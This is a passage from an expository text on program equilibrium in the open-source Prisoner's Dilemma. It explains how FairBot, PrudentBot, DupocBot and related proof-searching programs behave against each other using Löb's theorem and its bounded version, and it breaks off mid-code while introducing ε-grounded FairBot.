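The agreement requires the players to be in contact beforehand, use the same programming language, copy the text exactly and agree on an outcome. One player might propose the program that gives both of them 2, while the other proposes one that gives herself 2.5 and her opponent 0.5. If each submits her own proposal, the texts don't match and both get 0. Strangers from separate communities can't use the arrangement because they have had no chance to settle any of this.

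Howard suggests standardising only the subroutine that a program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program could find this subroutine in its opponent's text and cooperate if it matches its own, even if the rest of their code differs. This would make agreement easier, but a mimic could include the standard subroutine and never run it. To rule that out, a program has to work out what the rest of its opponent's code does, the kind of reasoning CliqueBot avoids.

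Another option is to give each program a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a patch, because the designers still have to do all the reasoning about whom to trust before the programs meet. They must include only programs that will cooperate in return, and the lists are awkward to update. Suppose A and B are on each other's lists, and their designers want to add a third program. Adding it to A's list changes A's text, so B no longer recognises A and defects. If A still has the old B on its list, A cooperates and gets −1. The designers therefore have to change both programs at the same time, each time they add a program.

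## Programs that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

Instead of relying on a list of approved texts, Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself whether to trust an opponent it has never seen. It can't simply run the opponent, because that could lead to the endless simulation that Howard described. Their program, FairBot, reads the opponent's source and looks for a proof of what the opponent will do:

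```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, and the search covers proofs of every length. FairBot refers to its own source code by self-quotation, as CliqueBot does.

FairBot is unexploitable. If it cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and since PA proves only truths, X does cooperate. The argument assumes nothing about X and works for any proof system that proves only truths. Duclaux and colleagues use it for a version of FairBot that limits the length of proofs.

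Against CooperateBot, FairBot quickly finds a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so both cooperate and each gets 2. PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot and each gets 0.

### Löb's theorem

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The outcome is hard to predict from the code, which looks consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, and such a proof seems to need a proof about the first program, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues described a length-limited FairBot to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% guessed that it would defect against itself.

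The theorem uses the symbol □ from the proofs about decision problems. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, separates two statements that are easy to run together. "PA ⊢ φ" is our own claim, made from outside, that PA proves the sentence φ. "□φ" is a sentence of arithmetic with the same meaning, which PA can use inside its own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA can prove φ itself. This is surprising because PA proves only truths, so □φ → φ is true for every φ, yet PA can prove it only when it can also prove φ. If φ is the contradiction ⊥, then □φ → φ means that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

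The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a proof that relies on three facts about □:

- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), which lets it apply "if φ, then ψ" inside □.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ.

It also relies on Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ there is a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Given that PA proves line 1 below, it proves every other line too:

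1. □φ → φ (the assumption)
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) (how we built ψ)
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) (from line 2)
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) (from line 3, applying the conditional inside □)
5. □ψ → □□ψ (the last of the three facts)
6. □ψ → □φ (from lines 4 and 5)
7. □ψ → φ (from lines 6 and 1)
8. ψ (from lines 7 and 2)
9. □ψ (because PA has just proved ψ)
10. φ (from lines 7 and 9)

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Take two FairBots with different texts, so that the argument can't rely on their being copies. Let F be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and S the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The symbol ∧ means "and". PA can prove each of these lines:

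1. □S → F (the first FairBot's code)
2. □F → S (the second FairBot's code)
3. (□F ∧ □S) → (F ∧ S) (from lines 1 and 2)
4. □(F ∧ S) → (□F ∧ □S) (a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each)
5. □(F ∧ S) → (F ∧ S) (from lines 3 and 4)
6. F ∧ S (from line 5, by Löb's theorem)

Since PA proves only truths, both FairBots do cooperate. PA doesn't have to write out the endless chain of proofs about proofs. It only needs to prove line 5, that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both FairBots cooperate. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work.

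Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each needs a proof before it will cooperate. If two programs instead cooperate unless PA proves that their opponent will defect, they defect against each other, although their rule sounds more generous. The proof is the same six lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, since they cooperate and neither can be exploited.

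### Rewriting the opponent

Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and someone rewrites X as a new program, X′. If PA also proves that X′ cooperates with FairBot exactly when X does, then it proves that X′ cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates with X′ too. Adding a comment doesn't change this result, and neither does adding the 7 times 13 calculation that distinguished programs A and B, since PA can prove the product.

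*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a shorter version of the 2014 paper, compares FairBot with the two original CliqueBots. Howard's CliqueBot, written in BASIC, would have defected against McAfee's, which is a formula in the theory of computable functions. But a FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with one specified the way McAfee's was.

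FairBots don't need to share the same axioms. They cooperate if some common system can carry out the six-line proof and each FairBot's own axioms prove everything that this system proves. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA plus the true axiom "PA is consistent". But the false axiom makes the first FairBot exploitable by a program that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. PA is consistent, so this program always defects, but the FairBot with the false axiom can prove that the program cooperates. That FairBot therefore cooperates and gets −1.

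Rewriting an opponent without changing its outputs can also change how FairBot treats it, if PA can no longer prove that the opponent cooperates. Suppose program Z cooperates unless PA proves a contradiction. Z cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does, but PA can't prove this without proving its own consistency. FairBot therefore defects against Z and gets 3, though it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2.

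Barasz and colleagues prove that a whole class of programs, which they call modal agents, share this tolerance up to the same limit. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards simpler modal agents. If PA proves that two opponents act alike on every input, every modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot, which defects against an equivalent rewriting of itself, isn't a modal agent.

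### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, but it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues count this as a waste, and they designed PrudentBot to avoid it:

```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if (PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
            and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. Like FairBot, PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it can't be exploited either. The added DefectBot test makes PrudentBot defect against opponents that cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

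FairBot has to pass the DefectBot test if PrudentBot is to cooperate with it, and this is where PA alone is too weak. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that, and FairBot would cooperate. So anyone who wants to prove that FairBot defects must first rule out that PA is inconsistent, and PA can't do this. PA+1 can, in three steps:

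1. PA proves that DefectBot defects against FairBot.
2. PA is consistent, so it doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot.
3. FairBot therefore finds no proof, and defects.

The same steps show that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot passes its own test. PA can prove that PA+1 proves these facts. Against FairBot or another PrudentBot, PrudentBot is then left with only FairBot's condition, and the six-line argument shows mutual cooperation in both cases. A PrudentBot that used PA for both proofs would defect against a copy of itself.

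Barasz and colleagues remark that PrudentBot could cooperate with more programs, without becoming any less safe, if it used a still stronger system for its DefectBot test. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, which defects in return, and both get 0. If PrudentBot ran its DefectBot test in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, the two would cooperate.

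Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can't do PrudentBot's job, which includes cooperating with FairBot and defecting against CooperateBot, without considering how its opponent would treat some third program. Suppose X's move depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's move against X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, and PA can prove that too. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so X can't distinguish the two opponents and cooperates with CooperateBot as well. The two opponents differ in their output on some other input.

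### Four programs against each other

These are the payoffs for each pairing, with the row program's first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If each program plays all four once, including a copy of itself, CooperateBot gets 2 in total, DefectBot 3, FairBot 6 and PrudentBot 7. PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot only because of its match with CooperateBot.

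Any pairing of FairBots and PrudentBots is a program equilibrium. It is also stable if the two designers can switch programs together, as *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen, 2017) notes for FairBot against PrudentBot. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no equilibrium that is stable in this way, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation.

### Why no program is best against everyone

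Any program can meet an opponent that defects against it just for its text. Modal agents can't do this, but there is no best program even when only modal agents are considered. Barasz and colleagues state that for any two modal agents, either they make the same moves against every modal opponent, or some modal opponent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

The paper's example of such an opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and they get 0. TrollBot responds to what X does in a different match, not to how X's code is written. The mind reader who pays would-be two-boxers treats decision theories in much the same way. So even when opponents that respond to a program's text are ruled out, no single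 program does best against all the others.

Another obstacle is deciding what "unexploitable" should mean. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two make the same move against every opponent. But their texts differ, so an opponent that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot will defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. The opponent gets 3 and JustBot gets −1. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents treat FairBot and JustBot alike. A standard based only on modal opponents would therefore rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, even though an opponent that compares texts can exploit JustBot.

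A program can also fail to cooperate because its axioms are too weak. Let PA+K be PA with K consistency axioms added one after another. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, but proving that WaitFairBot_K cooperates requires proving this consistency, which takes axioms stronger than PA+K. The ordinary FairBot therefore finds no proof, and both programs defect. A FairBot that used PA+(K+1) would cooperate with WaitFairBot_K but not with WaitFairBot_(K+1). Barasz and colleagues sketch a proof that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough.

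"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" leaves open the possibility that some weaker standard might still pick out a best program. It also suggests that PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, which either ignore others' predicted behaviour, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, or respond to it sensibly. It describes TrollBot as unlikely to arise naturally. That is plausible for TrollBot, which rewards a foolish habit, but less plausible for all programs whose choices depend on how their opponent treats others.

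### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues think that people who object to exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, are picturing it as a person. Their counterexample is a common cold. You would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, from where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates whatever you do. Cooperating in return would mean going out to infect people, which nobody feels obliged to do for the virus. They add that it would be different if the virus could predict your behaviour and respond to it, or if you cared about the virus's welfare as much as your friends' health. In the latter case, the payoffs would no longer make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

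The example shows that an unconditional cooperator does not earn cooperation simply by cooperating. Under LDT, the same is true of the stone with "cooperate" written on it.

Critch and colleagues suggest another reason to prefer PrudentBot. PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. The payoff table supports this, since DefectBot gets points only from CooperateBot. In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, everyone gets 2 per match, so the share of CooperateBots can drift upwards. Once it passes two thirds, a newly arrived DefectBot averages more than 2 and does better than the bots already there. PrudentBots prevent this drift because a CooperateBot loses a point in each match with a PrudentBot.

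PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot can disappear if opponents' moves depend on how it treats CooperateBot. Suppose KindBot is a FairBot that also requires a proof that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. KindBot is unexploitable, and it cooperates with its own copy, with FairBot and with CooperateBot. It defects against PrudentBot, which gets 0. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 1 against each CooperateBot and loses 2 against each KindBot. It scores higher overall only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as KindBots, and the logic doesn't determine how common either will be.

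PrudentBot's test can also make it defect against an opponent whose move does depend on PrudentBot's. The program T ignores its input, works out what a certain agent does against T, and makes the same move. If T copies FairBot, the two cooperate, by Löb's theorem. If T copies PrudentBot and PrudentBot cooperated, T would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot, and so fail the DefectBot test. PrudentBot therefore defects, T does the same, and both get 0. An FDT agent who knew how T worked would cooperate and get 2. PrudentBot uses an opponent's treatment of DefectBot to judge whether that opponent's cooperation is conditional. This is usually accurate, but it gives the wrong result for T because T's move depends on PrudentBot through a calculation inside T, not through T's input.

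### Computing what the programs do

FairBot is not a program in the usual sense because, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* points out, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. A program that searched through all proofs would stop if it found the right one, but otherwise it would search forever and never return D. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore describe their agents as consulting an oracle that determines what is provable, and Critch and colleagues call such agents physically impossible.

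We can still compute what modal agents would do against each other, because their moves depend on formulas built from □, and the logic of such formulas, GL, is decidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the memory a computer needs to decide a formula of GL grows only polynomially with the formula's length. For example, in Arbital's *Modal combat*, FairBot's move against DefectBot reduces to □⊥, which is false, so FairBot defects.

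One way to do the calculation uses a series of levels. At level 0, every sentence that begins with □ counts as true. At each later level, □φ counts as true if φ was true at all lower levels. A modal agent's formula mentions its opponent's moves only inside □, so the lower levels fix its move at each new one. The moves eventually stop changing, and the one they settle on is the agent's actual move:

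| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| Move against FairBot by a PrudentBot that uses only PA | C | D | D | D |

The last row shows again why PrudentBot needs PA+1. At level 0, which behaves like a world where PA is inconsistent, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. A PrudentBot that uses only PA has to count level 0, so it can't prove at any later level that FairBot defects against DefectBot. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot can disregard level 0 and prove this, because FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 onwards.

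Barasz and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that computes the outcomes of such matches, and Critch and colleagues describe it as fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents. Designers could use it to hold a real tournament if everyone submitted a formula instead of a program. This answers the worry that the results don't describe anything definite, but it doesn't let FairBot play against any text it receives, because the Haskell program needs a formula for both sides. To play against an arbitrary program, FairBot would need a limit on its search for a proof, after which it would defect.

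## Proof search with a limited budget

A computer could run FairBot if the search covered only proofs up to a certain length. Critch counts symbols, because a proof of only three lines could contain a line too long for any computer to store. Critch and colleagues call the resulting program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and pair it with CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Duclaux and colleagues write the names as DupocBot and CupodBot:

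```
def DupocBot(X):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "X(DupocBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D

def CupodBot(X):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "X(CupodBot) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The number k is the program's budget. Only finitely many strings have k symbols or fewer, so both programs always halt.

A small budget can change a program's move. DefectBot always defects, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so CupodBot with a budget of ten cooperates with it and gets −1. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects. DupocBot makes the opposite error when its budget is too small, defecting even against CooperateBot.

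DupocBot is unexploitable at every budget, for the same reason as FairBot. CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent will defect, so it never gets 3 by defecting against a cooperator, but an opponent can exploit it.

### Why two DupocBots cooperate

The argument that two FairBots cooperate used Löb's theorem, which puts no limit on the length of proofs. If proofs are limited to k symbols, the regress seems to prevent cooperation, because an endless chain of proofs about proofs can't fit within that limit.

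Working up from smaller budgets doesn't help either, because DupocBot with budget k never asks what a DupocBot with a smaller budget would do. What settles the question is Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Let S be the proof system, which can be PA or something stronger. In the form needed here, the theorem is:

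If S proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all large k, then S proves p(k) for all large k.

For two DupocBots, p(k) is "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its own copy". The proof follows the old one but keeps track of lengths. It uses a smaller budget j, such as the square root of k, and a sentence ψ(k) that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most j symbols, then p(k)". For all large k, S can prove each of these lines:

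1. □ₖp(k) → p(k) (DupocBot's code)
2. ψ(k) ↔ (□ⱼψ(k) → p(k)) (how we built ψ)
3. □ⱼψ(k) → □ₖp(k) (explained below)
4. □ⱼψ(k) → p(k) (from lines 3 and 1)
5. ψ(k) (from lines 4 and 2)
6. □ⱼψ(k) (explained below)
7. p(k) (from lines 4 and 6)

Line 3 holds because S can check its own proofs. Given a proof of ψ(k) with at most j symbols, S can also prove that this proof exists, and the two proofs together yield p(k). Critch and colleagues assume the second proof is longer than the first by at most a constant factor, so their combined length is at most a fixed multiple of j, which is well below k when k is large.

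The regress disappears at line 6. Lines 1 to 5 are a single proof that covers every large k, so its length is fixed. Deriving ψ(k) in S for a particular k adds only a few symbols and the number k itself. If k is a trillion, writing it takes 40 binary digits, while j is a million.

So p(k) is true for large k, and since DupocBot cooperates only when it finds a proof, both searches must succeed. The theorem shows that this happens above some budget, but not what that budget is.

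Critch extends the result to programs with different source code and budgets, provided each program cooperates whenever it can prove its opponent's cooperation within its budget plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's source. The allowance leaves room to write out the opponent's budget, which is part of the opponent's source. Any two such programs cooperate once both budgets are large enough, so adding a comment or changing the programming language can't make them defect against each other, as it does with CliqueBots.

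The result also extends to agents whose actions are partly random. Critch and colleagues describe a DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two of these bots play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least 80% if q is 0.9.

The simplest proof search is too slow to run a match between DupocBots in practice. It goes through all strings in alphabetical order, and with 100 printable characters there are 10²⁰ strings of length ten. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a programmer could put the known proof of mutual cooperation first, and both programs would stop almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run the match with a cleverer search, and they leave open how far the two programs could differ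 before this stopped working.

Critch also thinks these matches are a problem for CDT. Suppose two DupocBots run on separate computers and print their moves at the same moment. Nothing the first prints can affect what the second prints, so on causal grounds the first should print D. Critch replies that no program can get 3 against DupocBot, which cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. A causal theorist can again attribute the cooperation to the source code, which the opponent read earlier.

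### When the proof of defection fulfils itself

Like their counterparts with no limit on proofs, two CupodBots defect against each other once k is large, because a proof that they defect makes them defect. With a tiny budget they cooperate, because neither finds the proof.

Critch and colleagues argue that two companies may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they open their books to each other, a prediction of defection can become self-fulfilling. They suggest that an institution that expects to become transparent should first adopt a rule like DupocBot's. Two institutions with that rule could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and attach records of their inspections of each other. The statement would give each side the evidence its rule requires, without being a contract or enforcing anything.

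Such a statement relies on its own truth more directly than the proof above, which uses the artificial sentence ψ. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem also has a proof that refers to itself as a whole, and list this as the first of ten open problems.

The other surprises come from programs that look for proofs of conditionals. CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, which is surprising because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. A short proof that both cooperate could be extended by a few symbols to prove each one's conditional, which would make both cooperate. The bounded theorem then implies that they do cooperate. CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot for the same reason.

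DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues meant it to forestall exploitation, and gave its cooperation with CooperateBot as an easy example. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. For large k, DIMCID defects against every program, CooperateBot included:

1. Suppose DIMCID has a short proof that it defects.
2. If it defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true, because its first half is false.
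3. A short proof that DIMCID defects therefore gives a short proof of the conditional.
4. When DIMCID finds a proof of the conditional, it defects.
5. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem it does.

The argument does not depend on the opponent. CIMCIC avoids this because its conditional would automatically be true if it defected, but finding a proof of the conditional makes it cooperate. Two experts in this kind of reasoning and a third author got a supposedly easy case wrong, which is some evidence that informal checking is not enough for these outcomes.

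### Fixing the proof system

Critch and colleagues allow any proof system that extends PA and handles proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues use a specific system, S, which adds to PA two constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but does not specify which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

They can prove in S a weaker version of what the earlier paper assumed about the work needed to check a proof. Their bound grows as the sixteenth power of the proof's length instead of in proportion to it. This is enough for the bounded theorem, which only requires S to check proofs whose length grows as a power of log k. But the budgets may have to be very large, because the sixteenth power of log₂ k doesn't drop below k until k is about 3 × 10³². Critch expects the work of checking a proof in practical systems to be roughly proportional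 to the proof's length, which would make the threshold much lower.

Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them for that one bound. Language-model agents wrote most of it over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and statements. Lean's checker rejects any faulty step, whoever wrote it. Readers still have to check that ten basic definitions, such as the definition of a proof's length, mean what they should, and they have to trust the logic library the formalization builds on.

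The formalization covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairings, including each program with a copy of itself. It proves what each program would do instead of running the searches, which would take far too long. It settles 69 pairings and shows how the outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs.

### Swapping the two actions

DupocBot against CupodBot is one of the settled pairings. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. They saw an argument from symmetry, since each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but the proof checker inside the programs might not treat the two letters alike. If proofs about C were slightly shorter than proofs about D, one program's search could succeed while the other's failed.

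In S the argument works, because Duclaux and colleagues built the system to treat the two actions alike:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two action constants throughout. The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, and S includes the action axiom in both orders. The result is therefore a valid proof of the exchanged statement, and it has the same length.
2. Exchange C and D everywhere in DupocBot, including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot. The same exchange turns CupodBot into DupocBot.
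3. Exchange everything in the match between them. Each program becomes the other, each search succeeds or fails as before, and each move is reversed. So CupodBot's move must be the opposite of DupocBot's.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The first two steps have a complication, because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the action constants leaves an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression that contains the constants, so exchanging them turns the program's name into the name of its mirror image.

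For every shared budget k, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. Each bot searches for a proof of a true statement about the other's action, but both searches fail because neither statement has a proof of at most k symbols. The proof of this result relies on the symmetry of S, so the conjecture remains open for systems that treat the two actions differently.

### A cooperator that DupocBot may not recognise

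CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot:

```
def CupodTrollBot(X):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "X is CupodBot":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Here, "is" means "has exactly the same text as." When CupodTrollBot meets DupocBot, the statement it tries to prove is false, so its search fails and it cooperates, whatever k is. DupocBot would also cooperate if it could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether such a proof exists depends on an open question. If the proof exists, both programs get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodTrollBot gets −1.

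Here are DupocBot's results at large budgets, with the same k for both programs:

| Opponent | Opponent's move against DupocBot | DupocBot's move | DupocBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | 2 |
| DupocBot | C | C | 2 |
| CIMCIC | C | C | 2 |
| CupodBot | C | D | 3 |
| CupodTrollBot | C | open | 2 or 3 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 0 |
| DIMCID | D | D | 0 |

DupocBot defects against at least one of the first five opponents, even though all five cooperate with it. It tests only the opponent's output, but it cooperates only if it can find a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates.

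These five programs act differently against other opponents, so the table alone doesn't show DupocBot treating equivalent programs differently. A better test is to rewrite CupodTrollBot so that it checks its opponent's text directly, as CliqueBot does. At large budgets, the original and the rewritten version make the same move against every opponent. DupocBot can easily prove that the rewritten version cooperates, since it only has to show that two texts differ. If it can't prove the same of the original, it cooperates with the rewritten version and exploits the original, even though they differ only in how they are written.

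DupocBot does better when it fails to find the proof, so this opponent gives its designer no reason to improve the search. CupodTrollBot does worse, and its designer could raise its payoff from −1 to 2 by making the rewrite. Critch and colleagues suggest that DupocBots could in this way push a whole population towards cooperation that others can easily verify, but leave the conditions for this as an open problem.

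### What it costs to show that a search failed

A proof is a short record that a search succeeded, but a failed search leaves no such record. The obvious way to show that no proof of up to k symbols exists is to list every string of up to that length and check each one, and that list is vastly longer than k symbols.

There might be a shortcut, but Duclaux and colleagues show that no shortcut can always fit within the budget. Their example is a self-defeating program called AntiBot, which works like this when it plays its own copy:

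```
def AntiBot(X):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "AntiBot(AntiBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If AntiBot found a proof that it defects against its copy, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. S proves only truths, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols. Proving that the search failed, and that AntiBot defects as a result, must then take more than k symbols. So S cannot always show, within k symbols, that a failed search sends a program to its last line.

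AntiBot is a special case because it searches for a proof of a statement about its own defection. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of a plain falsehood about its opponent's text, in this case that DupocBot is CupodBot, and the AntiBot example doesn't rule out a short proof that this search fails. The obstacle is that such a proof would also prove that S has no short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if S had a short proof of one, it would also have a short proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, and the search would succeed.

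Let Con(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. By Gödel's second theorem, S cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for any particular n, since that requires only a finite check. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. They call the question of whether S has such a proof the bounded consistency problem.

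Logicians have studied the length of such proofs since the 1970s. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that the length of the statement grows only like log n, while the known proofs grow like a power of n. For PA, *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives the two main bounds. Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0, and Pavel Pudlák proved that its length is at most polynomial in n.

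Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives a tighter upper bound, proportional to n, for some theories with finitely many axioms and a suitable proof system. PA isn't one of them, because it has infinitely many axioms. Even a proportional bound wouldn't be enough for DupocBot, because it could allow a proof of 2n symbols, which doesn't fit into a budget of n.

### Larger budgets

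The polynomial bound suggests that DupocBot could recognise CupodTrollBot if it had a much larger budget than CupodTrollBot. If the proof needed n² symbols, for example, where n is CupodTrollBot's budget, a DupocBot with a budget of a trillion could vet a CupodTrollBot with a budget of a little under a million. This would let a large program judge a small one, but two programs couldn't judge each other this way, because each would need a larger budget than the other.

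A larger budget may also help little against an opponent that searches for proofs in a stronger system. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectures that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T plus the axiom "T is consistent". If he is right, a DupocBot that reasons in PA would need a budget that grows faster than any power of n to show that a search for PA+1 proofs of length up to n had failed.

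PrudentBot runs into the same difficulty. Critch and colleagues asked whether it has a version with a budget, and Duclaux and colleagues supply one, which runs both of the original's tests with a limit of k symbols on each proof. To pass DupocBot on the second test, PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot does defect, but only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so PrudentBot must prove that the search fails. The original PrudentBot proved such facts in PA+1, but it can't do so when every program searches in S with the same budget. Whether the budgeted PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copy, is an open question, though in each match the two programs either both cooperate or both defect.

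One possible repair is to give PrudentBot a larger budget for the DefectBot test alone, since the known consistency proofs are only polynomially long. The larger budget would replace the stronger axioms used before.

The problem also arises in games with more than two actions. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and more harmful. They describe a program that searches first for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroaches if it finds neither. To prove that this program will defect, an opponent has to show that the program's first search failed. They left open how to design the program so that it cooperates with DupocBot and reaches mutual defection with a program that encroaches unless it can prove defection.

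## The program that runs its opponent and copies the result

DupocBot may defect against CupodTrollBot because it can't prove that CupodTrollBot's search will fail. A program that simply ran CupodTrollBot would see it cooperate and wouldn't need a proof. The simplest program of this kind runs its opponent, gives it the program's own source as input, and copies the result:

```
def MimicBot(X):
    return X(MimicBot)
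```

MimicBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But two MimicBots never return an action, because each simulates the other endlessly, as Howard described. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld says that MimicBot would work if one designer submitted it first, because the second designer would see that it copies its opponent and would submit a program that cooperates.

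Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with one extra line. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent, and otherwise does what MimicBot does:

```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability epsilon:
        return C
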